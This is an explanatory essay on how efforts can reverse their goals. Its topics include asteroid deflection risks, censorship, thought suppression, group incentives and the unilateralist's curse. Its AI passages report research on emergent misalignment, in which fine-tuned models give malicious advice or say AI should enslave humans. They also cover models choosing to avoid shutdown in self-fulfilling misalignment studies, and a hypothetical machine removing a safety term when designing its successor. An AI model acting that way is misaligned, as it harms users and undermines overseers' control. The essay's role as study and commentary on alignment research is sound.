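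Steering an asteroid towards the Earth is harder than steering it away, but Sagan and Ostro didn't think it was many times harder. They calculated that nuclear explosions totalling about 60 megatons could turn the asteroid 1991 OA into the Earth's path in 2070.

Even a survey that only located asteroids would help an attacker. Astronomers then knew of about 100 kilometre-sized asteroids that cross the Earth's orbit, and only about one of these a century would come close enough for an attacker to use. They estimated that about 2,000 existed, so an attacker with a full list would have a suitable asteroid about every five years.

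Sagan and Ostro still thought a survey was reasonable. They advised looking for asteroids now and building deflection systems only after finding one on a collision course, which would probably leave decades to prepare. Comets from the outer solar system might give only a few months' warning, but Sagan and Ostro thought a defence against those was beyond anyone's means.

The case for waiting depends on the baseline. Let m be the chance per century that someone uses the technology to cause an impact. Building a perfect deflection system is worse than never building one only if m is above one in 5,000. But if people who waited could still stop 95% of impacts, building early prevents only the other 5%, a risk of one in 100,000 per century. Early building is then an expected reversal if m is above one in 100,000.

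*Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection*, written for Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving to charity, replies that m is very small. (SSSBs are small solar system bodies, such as asteroids and comets.) An asteroid can be pushed almost anywhere else to save the Earth, but hitting the Earth takes precise aim and probably several corrections along the way, and a defender with the same technology only has to spoil the aim once. An attack would also take months to arrive, by which time the political quarrel behind it might be over. Most states want weapons that destroy particular targets, and anyone who wants to kill everybody could do it more cheaply with a contagious disease.

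These are good reasons to think that an asteroid attack is unlikely, but they don't show that its chance is below one in 100,000. Even an extremely unlikely attack could be likelier than a natural impact, and the philosopher Toby Ord thinks that a self-inflicted impact may be. Astronomers have also found most of the large asteroids since 1994, which reduces the remaining natural danger and so the benefit of a defence. On the other hand, companies that want to mine asteroids may develop ways of moving them anyway, in which case a deflection programme would only make misuse possible sooner.

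### Censorship that opens the gate

A censor wants fewer people to know something, but trying to suppress it can draw attention to it. In 2003 the singer Barbra Streisand sued over an aerial photograph of her house, one of thousands in an online record of the Californian coast. Six people had downloaded the photograph before the lawsuit. In the month after the news broke, more than 400,000 people visited the website. When an attempt to hide something makes more people look at it, people now call this the "Streisand effect".

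The political scientists William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts studied a less obvious kind of reversal in 2018. On 29 September 2014, during large protests in Hong Kong, the Chinese government suddenly blocked Instagram on the mainland. Hobbs and Roberts collected posts tagged with a mainland location. The block cut the average number of people posting each day in their sample nearly in half, from 6,368 to 3,376, so there was no Streisand effect.

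The people who stayed had to use a virtual private network (VPN), a program that reaches blocked sites through a computer abroad. In one day, an app called VPN Express rose from 1,229th to sixth among iPhone downloads in China. VPNs also gave users access to Twitter, Facebook and political Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked earlier. The number of new Twitter accounts in the sample rose by more than 600%.

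Most of the newcomers wanted entertainment. Nearly 80% of the first accounts they followed belonged to entertainers or athletes, and only 1% of their first ten posts mentioned politics in Hong Kong. But by their second day, they mentioned it about as often as established users. Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect. It can happen when people only want to keep a habit, even if they aren't angry about censorship or curious about what the government is hiding.

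The block reduced the number of people who saw photographs of the protests on Instagram, but it also led more people to visit sites that were already blocked, at least for a time. It therefore brought about the opposite of what officials wanted only if they also wanted to keep people away from those sites. Three years later, among Twitter users who discussed the death of the dissident Liu Xiaobo, about three times as many as expected had joined in the week after the block. But sign-ups that week were about six times the usual number, so the newcomers were less political on average than other new users.

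A crisis can have a similar effect without any new censorship. Chang, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 increased censorship circumvention and access to sensitive topics in China*, found that people who looked for news about the pandemic then came across unrelated information that could damage the government.

Censorship is more likely to work when it is gradual, when people have a substitute, and when they fear punishment for evading it. The Chinese government slowed Google down for years before blocking it in 2014, which may have given users time to gradually stop using it. Censorship also works better when few people want the hidden material. Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, gave people in China free access to the uncensored internet and found that access alone didn't lead them to look for politically sensitive information. People who were also temporarily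 encouraged to look for it kept doing so after the encouragement stopped.

### Trying not to think of a white bear

People can also try to censor their own thoughts. In 1987 the psychologist Daniel Wegner and three colleagues asked students to say whatever came into their heads for five minutes, but to try not to think of a white bear and to ring a bell whenever they thought of one. The students thought of it more than once a minute. Afterwards the researchers told them to think of white bears, and they did so more often than students who had been told to think of them from the start. This later increase is called rebound.

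Wegner's explanation was that suppression takes two mental processes. One looks for something else to think about, and the other keeps checking for the unwanted thought. To check for thoughts of a white bear, the mind has to keep the idea of one at hand.

In a 2020 meta-analysis, Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis combined later experiments and found that rebound does occur on average. Thoughts increased during suppression only when people also had another mental task, such as remembering a number. Suppression can therefore succeed while it lasts and backfire afterwards, so the result depends on when researchers count the thoughts.

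Suppressing a thought works better when people have something specific to think about instead. When Wegner's group told students to think of a red Volkswagen whenever the white bear came to mind, the rebound shrank. This resembles the finding that censorship is easier when people have a substitute for the blocked site.

Practice may help too. In a study published in 2023, Zulkayda Mamat and Michael Anderson trained 120 adults for three days to block particular thoughts as soon as a reminder appeared. People who practised on their fears later found them less vivid, and their mental health improved. Trying not to think about something therefore doesn't generally make people think about it more.

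### A machine that knows what people value

In Wegner's theory, the checking process has to contain a description of the unwanted thing. Yudkowsky's 2017 worry about AI has the same structure. He worried that a machine that represents human values, V, exactly would pursue −V if a single sign were flipped, and would also be easier to blackmail.

Yudkowsky considered adding a second term, W, so that the machine pursues V + W, with W treating something harmless as the worst possible event. He suggested a piece of paper with a particular meaningless string of characters on it. Suppose V can never go below −1,000, and W subtracts a million for each such paper. If a fault then flips the sign, the machine gains far more from printing papers than from making people miserable, so it fills the universe with paper. That would still kill everyone, but he only wanted to rule out something worse. A blackmailer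 would also threaten to print papers instead of hurting people.

He thought the patch would fail because the machine would remove it. A machine that aims to prevent those papers will look for what could cause someone to print them. Practically the only cause is that W singles them out, since nobody would bother otherwise. So when the machine designs its successor, it will leave W out, and the successor will have only V. A possible fix is for W to single out an event that nobody minds and that will happen occasionally anyway, so that removing W wouldn't prevent it.

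Yudkowsky preferred to keep the dangerous information out of early machines. Such a machine would carry out limited tasks and avoid all large effects except those its operators had approved, so it wouldn't need a full account of human values. If people trained it with examples, they would give death and everything worse than death the same label, "bad". Flipping the sign could then still lead to a catastrophe, but the machine couldn't pick out the cruellest one.

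He didn't apply this rule to every danger. A calculator that answers 34 is very close in design to one that answers −34, and engineers just try to prevent the error. He thought any machine powerful enough to save the world would unavoidably be close to one that could destroy it. Outcomes worse than death are a much smaller target, so designers can stay far away from them. The drawback is that leaving V out of a machine also prevents it from pursuing V.

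The 2019 sign error shows that a fault can invert a goal that a machine represents, but the goal in that case was only a rough guess at which texts people would prefer.

### Villains in the training data

In a 2023 LessWrong post, Cleo Nardo proposed a related idea about the characters that language models can imitate. Nardo claimed that training a chatbot to have a good quality makes it easier for users to get the exact opposite out of it, and called this the "Waluigi effect", after Luigi's villainous counterpart in Nintendo's games.

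Describing a particular honest, polite and helpful character takes a lot of information, but specifying its opposite then takes only a little more. Models also learn from fiction that where there is a rule, somebody usually breaks it. In stories, a hero often turns out to have been a villain all along, while the reverse is rarer, so a model's character could drift towards the villain in a long conversation and stay there. These arguments are plausible, but Nardo supported them mainly with theory and anecdotes.

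In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found something that looked similar. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with security holes, without disclosing them. When they then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, it sometimes gave malicious advice or said that AI should enslave humans. They called this emergent misalignment. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026), which discusses the result, gives a misalignment rate of about 20%, compared with zero before the training. When the users in the examples said they needed insecure code for a class on security, the same kind of code didn't have this effect, so the model seems to have learned from the apparent deceit and not just from the bad code.

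In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues produced the same effect by training models on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. One model trained to give bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when asked how to make money quickly. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than ridiculous ones.

To find out why, Wang and colleagues compared the patterns of activity inside the model before and after this training. One pattern that became stronger was also active when the model processed quotations from morally dubious characters. Artificially strengthening this "toxic persona" made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it in the misaligned models made them behave better. Several of the other patterns they found were related to sarcasm. They suggest that a model learns many characters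 from the text it is first trained on, and that training it to give bad answers makes the characters who would give such answers more prominent, including their other bad behavior.

This explains the results better than an inverted goal would. A model that pursued the opposite of what people want should give terrible answers nearly all the time, but Betley and colleagues' model gave mostly ordinary ones. The bad behaviour also varied with the training, which a single inverted goal wouldn't explain. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to talk about wanting control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity before the narrow training helps predict which questions it will answer badly afterwards. This fits the view that the training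 builds on something the model already contains.

If the Waluigi effect is right that learning to be good also teaches a model how to be bad, then models without safety training should be harder to corrupt. Wang and colleagues tested versions that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. These models became about as misaligned as safety-trained ones when they learned by copying bad answers, and *more* misaligned when they learned through reinforcement learning. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reports that safety training can increase or decrease later misalignment, depending on the training environment. So safety training may sometimes worsen later misalignment, but emergent misalignment doesn't require it.

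Emergent misalignment is also easy to undo, at least in this form. The misalignment score of a model that had learned insecure code dropped to 0.1% after 120 examples of secure code.

Ngo lists emergent misalignment as an example of indirect pessimization. The experiments don't meet the working definition, because the researchers chose bad training data to see what would happen. A real case would be a company corrupting its model with data it believed would make the model safer or more useful.

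### Warnings that AI models read

People who write about the dangers of AI may cause such a case without training a model themselves. Language models learn from text on the internet, which includes a lot about AI systems that lie, seek power and resist being switched off. If a model learns from this text how an AI is supposed to behave, the warnings could help cause the behavior they describe. This hypothesis is called self-fulfilling misalignment.

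*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training four language models that differed only in their training text about AI. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The researchers then described situations to each model and asked it to choose between a good action and a bad one, such as avoiding shutdown, that would serve many possible goals. The table shows how often the models chose the bad action before any further training. Some questions covered situations like those in the extra documents, and others came from a textbook the researchers had held back.

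| What the model read | Similar situations | Held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary internet text | 45% | 40% |
| The same, with most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The extra stories made up about 1% of the training text. Stories about bad behaviour raised the rate of bad actions by six points in situations like those in the stories, but didn't raise it on the held-back questions. After the usual training that turns a model into an assistant, the model trained on these stories chose bad actions less often than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues did get a lasting increase when they added the stories only near the end of the first stage of training.

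Removing text about AI made a larger difference, but this doesn't show that warnings from safety researchers were to blame, because the filter removed nearly all discussion of AI, including science fiction, news and anything favourable.

The model that did best was trained on millions of accounts of an AI choosing the good action, often after considering the harmful one. This is some evidence against the simplest version of Yudkowsky's remedy, because descriptions of bad behaviour did no harm when paired with the right choice. But Yudkowsky was worried about a rare fault in a very powerful machine, and average answers from a small model provide little evidence about that.

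OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes a similar test with a much more capable model, like o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of the documents about good behaviour, another on 230,000 about bad behaviour, and a third on neither. All three then learned to reason about mathematics and code, but received no safety training. On questions like those in the documents, the copies ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller than in the earlier study.

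This ranking did not hold in more realistic conversations. Both copies that had read about AI behaviour did at least as well as the copy that had read nothing extra, and the copy that had read about *bad* behaviour did best on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. When the models had to carry out tasks instead of answering, there was no significant difference on average. OpenAI has no firm explanation, but suggests that reading about failures may make them more salient to a model and so make good behaviour easier to learn later.

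These experiments give little reason to stop writing about the dangers of AI. The clearest increase was small and appeared in a small model, and the second study suggests that such effects may fade or even reverse in more capable models. Neither study measures how much the warnings help the people who read them.

### When attention favours the opposite

Suppose a back window at the library doesn't lock, and about one burglar a year discovers it. The librarians put up a notice asking visitors not to climb in through it. Honest visitors weren't going to climb in anyway, but dishonest visitors learn from the notice that they can. If three burglars a year now get in, the notice has increased the break-ins it was meant to prevent.

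If the notice also gives a number to call, and neighbours who read it stop 80% of attempts, then 0.6 burglars a year succeed and the notice has helped. In general, if publicity multiplies the number of attempts by k and leads people to stop a share s of them, it makes matters worse when

k(1 − s) > 1

If the notice triples the number of attempts, it is worthwhile only if people stop more than two-thirds of them. Publicity is therefore most dangerous when few people have thought of the harmful act, when it is easy to carry out, and when everyone else can do nothing to prevent it. The librarians would do better still to tell only the caretaker, who can mend the lock. Computer-security researchers often do the same, reporting a flaw privately to the software's maker and giving it time, commonly 90 days, before they publish.

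Early warnings about advanced AI were more like the notice without a phone number, because a reader who found them convincing could start an AI company more easily than make AI safe. The balance is much better for mirror life. When 38 scientists published a warning about it in Science in December 2024, nobody could yet build a mirror bacterium, and the scientists expected that doing so would take at least a decade. Biologists and their funders, however, could act on the warning at once by not pursuing mirror life. One of the 38, Kate Adamala, had already given up her own work towards a mirror cell.

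## Selection: when groups reward or retain those who work against the goal

In Ngo's account of perverse pessimization, a group says it wants X, but some members would lose something if X came about, or can get ahead by working against it. Members of such groups are less willing to make the kind of sacrifice Kate Adamala made when she gave up her own research because she came to think it was too dangerous.

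### Fear of success

Suppose a charity teaches children who read badly. Its director owes her salary, her reputation in the town and most of her friends to this problem. Then a local school finds a method that teaches nearly all of these children to read well in a month. The director should be delighted, but the method would close her charity and suggest it had been doing the wrong thing for years.

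Ngo argues that threats like this make people afraid of achieving their group's stated goal, especially powerful or long-standing members. He thinks they are most tempted to resist a solution when outsiders offer it, because accepting it can bring shame or envy. He explains environmentalists' opposition to nuclear power this way.

He adds that success gives people more to lose. Because it hurts to have hope and then lose it, some people prefer to see themselves as victims, and they resent anyone who does better. His example is incel communities, online groups of men who can't find a partner, where a member who found one would lose his community.

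### Gaining standing by flouting the rules

Ngo's other cause is what he calls vice signalling. Someone who defies his own group's values and gets away with it shows that he is powerful. Such behaviour usually starts in secret, but it is hard to hide, partly because people boast about it. Once everybody knows and nobody objects, members conclude that their leaders approve. Those who want to stay in favour then start punishing anyone who tries to enforce the rules. Ngo says that the US military, which professes to obey the law, typically persecutes members who expose crimes.

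He thinks the two causes reinforce each other. When a group punishes people for serving its goal, they learn to fear success. People who fear success then reward others for opposing the goal.

This argument is coherent, but Ngo supports it with anecdotes he doesn't investigate. He says he *expects* a lot of private cynicism in law and finance firms and among politicians. His most specific case fits the theory badly. Gerald Ratner, who ran a British chain of jewellers, joked in a 1991 speech that one of its products was cheap because it was "total crap". Ngo takes this as an attempt to signal cynicism. But Ratner was already in charge, customers stayed away after newspapers reported the joke, and he eventually lost his job. To show that flouting a group's values helps people rise, someone would have to compare the careers of those who did it with those of similar colleagues who didn't.

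Ngo also says he knows of no systematic way to detect such groups, though he considers extreme hypocrisy a strong hint. That leaves much to the observer's judgement, because groups that do a lot of good can also be hypocritical.

### Officials and rules

Older theories explain how a group can lose sight of its goal even if nobody fears success. The sociologist Robert Michels, an active member of the German Social Democrats from 1902 to 1907, wrote that "Democracy is inconceivable without organization" (*Oligarchy*, a selection from his book *Political Parties*). Workers needed a party to press their claims. But his summary, quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Michels, Robert*, was "Who says organization says oligarchy." He thought that any organization gives the people it elects power over those who elected them.

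Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024) accepts that large parties at least tend toward oligarchy. Workers who become full-time officials usually stop being working class, and the party gives them status and a comfortable income. According to *Oligarchy, Iron Law of*, other critics doubt that the tendency is universal or inevitable enough to be called an iron law.

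Even where Michels was right, the party may not have brought about the opposite of its goal. If the goal was to give ordinary workers more say in how Germany was run, the baseline is how much say they would have had without a party, which was probably very little. A party run by a few officials could still have improved on that.

Merton described a different route in a 1940 essay. An organization needs officials to follow its rules reliably, so it rewards those who do with steady promotion and a pension. Over time, these officials come to value the rules for their own sake, and "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value". Merton called this the displacement of goals. One of his examples was Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian who flew the explorer Richard Byrd over the South Pole. American officials refused Balchen citizenship because the expedition had interrupted the five years he had to spend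 in the United States.

The officials who turned Balchen away were following a residence rule that presumably usually gave sensible results, and they weren't trying to keep useful people out of the country. Displacement therefore produces results without regard to the goal, and some of them will be absurd.

### Surviving is not the same as doing harm

Anthony de Jasay (1989), in *Social Contract, Free Ride*, applied the idea of natural selection to institutions. The economics website Econlib summarizes his argument as an "Institutional Gresham's Law", after the rule that bad money drives good money out of circulation when the law fixes the exchange rate between them. Institutions that put their own growth first tend to outlast those that put their usefulness first, so the survivors needn't be good for anyone else.

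Econlib illustrates this with a story the economist Thomas Sowell told about his time in the US government. He was trying to find out whether unemployment in Puerto Rico came from the minimum wage or from hurricanes that damaged the sugar crop. When he proposed a way to test this, he expected congratulations but saw "looks of shock". About a third of the Labor Department's budget came from administering wage and hours laws. The story is one man's recollection, and it describes officials who didn't want to know whether a law did harm. Sowell allowed that they may have believed the law was benign.

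Selection that is unrelated to results makes groups indifferent to their goal rather than making them work against it. Suppose 30 groups campaign against pollution. Ten lower the local pollution index by one point, ten have no effect, and ten accidentally raise it by one point. Donors can't see these effects, so they support the 15 groups with the most moving leaflets. If leaflet quality is unrelated to results, about five groups of each kind survive, and their average effect is still about zero.

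Now suppose that donors give most where the air is getting worse. Two of the groups that lower pollution survive, along with five that do nothing and eight that raise it. The survivors raise the index by 0.4 points on average. As with the library's choice of reading schemes, selection makes the average worse only when it favours the options that do less good. If every group does some good to begin with, even this kind of selection can't make the survivors harmful on average. For example, if groups lower the index by one, two or three points and only the least effective survive, the survivors still lower it by one point on average.

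To explain reversal, we must therefore also assume that the group gains when its problem persists or grows. If it gains when the problem grows, it has a reason to make the problem worse. A group that gains when the problem persists has a reason to stop working before the problem is solved, which usually leaves things no worse than if it had never started.

An important exception is a group that can block other people's solutions. Suppose a campaign has brought a valley's air pollution index down from 100 to 90, and a company then offers a filter that would bring it down to 60. The campaigners, who only want their problem to last, get the council to refuse permission. If the company would have come anyway, the valley is 30 points worse off than it would have been without the campaign. This is the strongest version of Ngo's argument about outsiders, and it doesn't require anyone to want dirtier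 air.

In *The Need for Enemies*, Fergusson, Robinson and colleagues (2012) found evidence that some people allow a problem to continue. They studied the Colombian government's war against the FARC guerrillas. In their model, some politicians are elected because they are better than their opponents at fighting rebels, so they would lose that advantage if they defeated the rebels. After the three largest victories over FARC, the government reduced its efforts to eliminate the group, with larger reductions in politically important places. Those larger reductions are hard to explain by there being fewer rebels left to fight, although that might explain a general reduction.

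Fergusson and colleagues found that the government eased off against FARC after winning victories. That restraint would be a reversal only if FARC ended up stronger than if these politicians had never fought it.

A later Econlib article by Kevin Corcoran applies de Jasay's argument to activists. He imagines two groups working on a problem that has nearly disappeared. The group that admits this shrinks, while the one that insists things are worse than ever keeps raising money and is soon the only one left. He also expects people who enjoy activism for its own sake to stay after those who only wanted the result have left, and he cites research in which people who identified as activists reported greater well-being.

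In the comments, a reader doubted that many charities still work on smallpox. The reader also argued that groups have to persuade donors who don't share their devotion, which should push them towards problems most people care about. Corcoran agreed about smallpox but mentioned the March of Dimes, an American charity that fought polio and turned to birth defects once polio had almost disappeared. The reader saw nothing sinister in an experienced charity finding new work.

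The March of Dimes fits de Jasay's theory, because the organization outlived its purpose. It is also a good counterexample to the fear of success, because it funded Jonas Salk's polio vaccine, which did more than anything else to remove that purpose. A group that can change its goal doesn't need to preserve its old problem, so we should expect perverse pessimization mainly in groups that can't easily change goals, perhaps because their name, their expertise or their members' identity depends on one problem.

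### Punishing people who cooperate

Ngo connects the punishment of people who serve a group's goal with what economists call antisocial punishment. The main evidence comes from *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008), which reports an experiment repeated in 16 cities with a total of 1,120 students.

The students played in groups of four. In each round everyone received 20 tokens, worth real money, and chose how many to put into a shared project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to every member, including those who had put in nothing. If all four contributed everything, each ended the round with 32 tokens. If one member kept all 20 and the other three contributed everything, that member ended with 44 and the others with 24.

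Each group played ten rounds like this and ten in which members could pay to punish each other after seeing what the others had contributed. Each token a student spent took three from the person punished. Everyone was anonymous, and nobody learned who had punished them. Herrmann and colleagues counted punishment as antisocial if the person punished had contributed at least as much as the punisher.

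In all 16 cities, some students punished people who had cooperated. This was rare in Boston, but students in some other cities punished generous members as harshly as stingy ones. The table shows the average contribution, out of 20, in seven of the cities.

| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
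| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Across the 16 cities, contributions were much lower where there was more antisocial punishment (a rank correlation of −0.90). The option to punish increased cooperation in 11 cities, though the evidence was weak in some of them, and made no statistically significant difference in the other five. So antisocial punishment cancelled the benefit in some places, but the experiment doesn't establish that it pushed cooperation below what it was without punishment.

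The students in Athens, Riyadh and Muscat earned less on average when they could punish each other. Before any punishment, group members who contribute an average of c tokens earn an average of 20 + 0.6c. In Athens that was 23.8 tokens without the option to punish and 23.4 with it, and each token spent on punishment then reduced the group's total earnings by four. If the purpose of allowing punishment was to make the group richer, it had the opposite effect in those three samples.

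Revenge seems to be the main motive. Students who had lost tokens to punishment in one round did more antisocial punishment in the next, perhaps guessing that the generous members were responsible. Herrmann and colleagues also suggest a taste for dominance, a wish for everybody to behave alike, and irritation with do-gooders who make others look bad. Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries where the rule of law was weaker and where people were more tolerant of tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging, but a correlation across 16 groups of students can't show that one causes the other.

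The experiment is relevant to Ngo's argument because it shows that some people will pay to hurt those who help the group, even when doing so leaves them worse off. It is much weaker evidence about how organizations change. Players were anonymous, so they couldn't gain status by flouting the group's values. There were also no leaders or promotions, and nobody could join or leave, so the groups couldn't select for any kind of member. A test of vice signalling would have to let players see who punished whom and then choose a leader.

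### The unilateralist's curse

Harmful actions can also go ahead when everyone means well and nobody rewards such actions. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a project that any one of several people could carry out alone. Each wants to go ahead only if the project would do more good than harm, but each may misjudge it. A harmful project will therefore go ahead if even one of them mistakenly thinks it would do more good than harm.

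Let p be the chance that one person mistakes a harmful project for a good one, and N the number of people who could act. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that somebody goes ahead is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each of ten people has an independent 10% chance of error, the chance that at least one of them errs is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. With 20 people it is 88%. Nobody in the model is biased, since people underrate the project as often and by as much as they overrate it. But the most optimistic person decides for everyone, and that person is likely to be more optimistic in a larger group.

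Economists call the same problem in auctions the winner's curse. Armstrong (2016) writes in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner may have paid too much, since all the other bidders thought the item was worth less.

Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other landowners could have done the same. Austin reportedly thought a few rabbits would do little harm and would provide "a touch of home", but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. He pessimized his goal if he wanted to benefit the colony, but not if he just wanted rabbits to hunt.

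Independent action can still do more good than harm despite the curse. Suppose the ten people also each have a 90% chance of recognizing a good project. Nearly every good project will then go ahead, along with 65% of the harmful ones. If a harmful project does as much damage as a good one does good, the ten do more harm than good only if more than about 61% of possible projects are harmful. Below that share, the world is better off than if nobody acted, though worse off than if the ten decided together.

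Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should act alone less often, and describe several ways to follow it.

People can share what they know before deciding. This is often the best start, but it may not produce agreement, and it doesn't help when the project is to publish dangerous information that the others don't yet have.

They can also allow for the curse in their own judgement. Someone considering acting alone should ask what the project is probably worth, given that everyone else with the same opportunity has decided against it. In one version of the model, the true value and the errors are both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If two people could act, each should do so only if the project's value looks higher than 0.54, and with four people the threshold rises to 1. Most people couldn't work out such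 a threshold for a real decision, but they can still demand a larger apparent benefit when many others could have acted.

Or they can keep their own opinion and let the group decide what to do. They might follow existing laws, hold a vote, or, if they can't communicate, imagine how a vote would go. If six of the ten have to approve the project, the chance that they wrongly go ahead falls from 65% to about 1 in 7,000, assuming their mistakes are independent. If all ten rely on the same faulty report, a vote won't help. In 1974, biologists collectively paused research that combined DNA from different organisms until they could agree on safety rules, which they did at the Asilomar conference the next year.

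The curse also works in reverse, when any one person can stop a project. If ten people each have a veto and a 10% chance of mistaking a good project for a bad one, they will block it 65% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues mention the United Nations Security Council, where any of five countries can veto a resolution, though countries often use their vetoes out of self-interest. Blocking a new project usually leaves things as they were, which is ordinary failure. A veto can cause a reversal when something valuable needs everyone's consent to continue, such as a ceasefire that all sides have to renew every year.

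The main objection is that many people who acted alone did a lot of good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, in 1971, and most of his colleagues with access would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is "not at all clear" that following their principle would have made history go better. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a critical forum post, cites this concession as a reason to reject their conclusion.

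They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They also suggest that people in the past were too deferential for other reasons, so the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independence. Scientists now win prizes for being first, which may have removed most of that deference. Both replies are plausible, but neither includes a count of good and bad unilateral acts.

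Ellsberg's case also shows how the principle could protect the groups Ngo worries about. If a group punishes members who take its stated values seriously, a vote among those members will favour silence. Bostrom and colleagues partly allow for this by suggesting that the vote, real or imagined, might include outsiders affected by the decision. A potential whistleblower could ask what the public would want, but it is easy to choose an answer that suits one's own opinion.

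### Why self-defeating groups don't take over

Ngo argues that perverse pessimization limits itself, because a group that works against its own purpose gets weaker and healthier groups replace it. He thinks big companies would be much better at fending off start-ups if their managers weren't so busy with internal politics.

Suppose that each year a share c of the sound groups in a field go bad, and that selection shrinks the number of bad groups relative to sound ones at a rate of s a year. If s is larger than c, the share of bad groups eventually settles at c ÷ s. With c at 1%, a tenth of the groups end up bad if s is 10%, and half do if s is 2%. If s is no larger than c, nearly all the groups end up bad.

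Bad groups lose support faster when the people who pay for them notice the results. Ratner's customers could go to another jeweller. A charity's donors usually don't receive its services, so they may keep giving for years to a charity that does harm. Taxpayers can't easily stop paying for a government department, and often no other body does the same job. De Jasay's argument therefore applies better to public agencies and charities than to shops.

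Some institutions can't be allowed to fail. If a country's government or army starts to work against its purpose, waiting for it to collapse could do more harm than the reversal itself, and the people who suffer most may not be the ones who caused it. Ngo therefore thinks that whistleblowers and reformers inside such institutions can do enormous good. He names Ellsberg and Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024 and risked most of his wealth to criticize it publicly.
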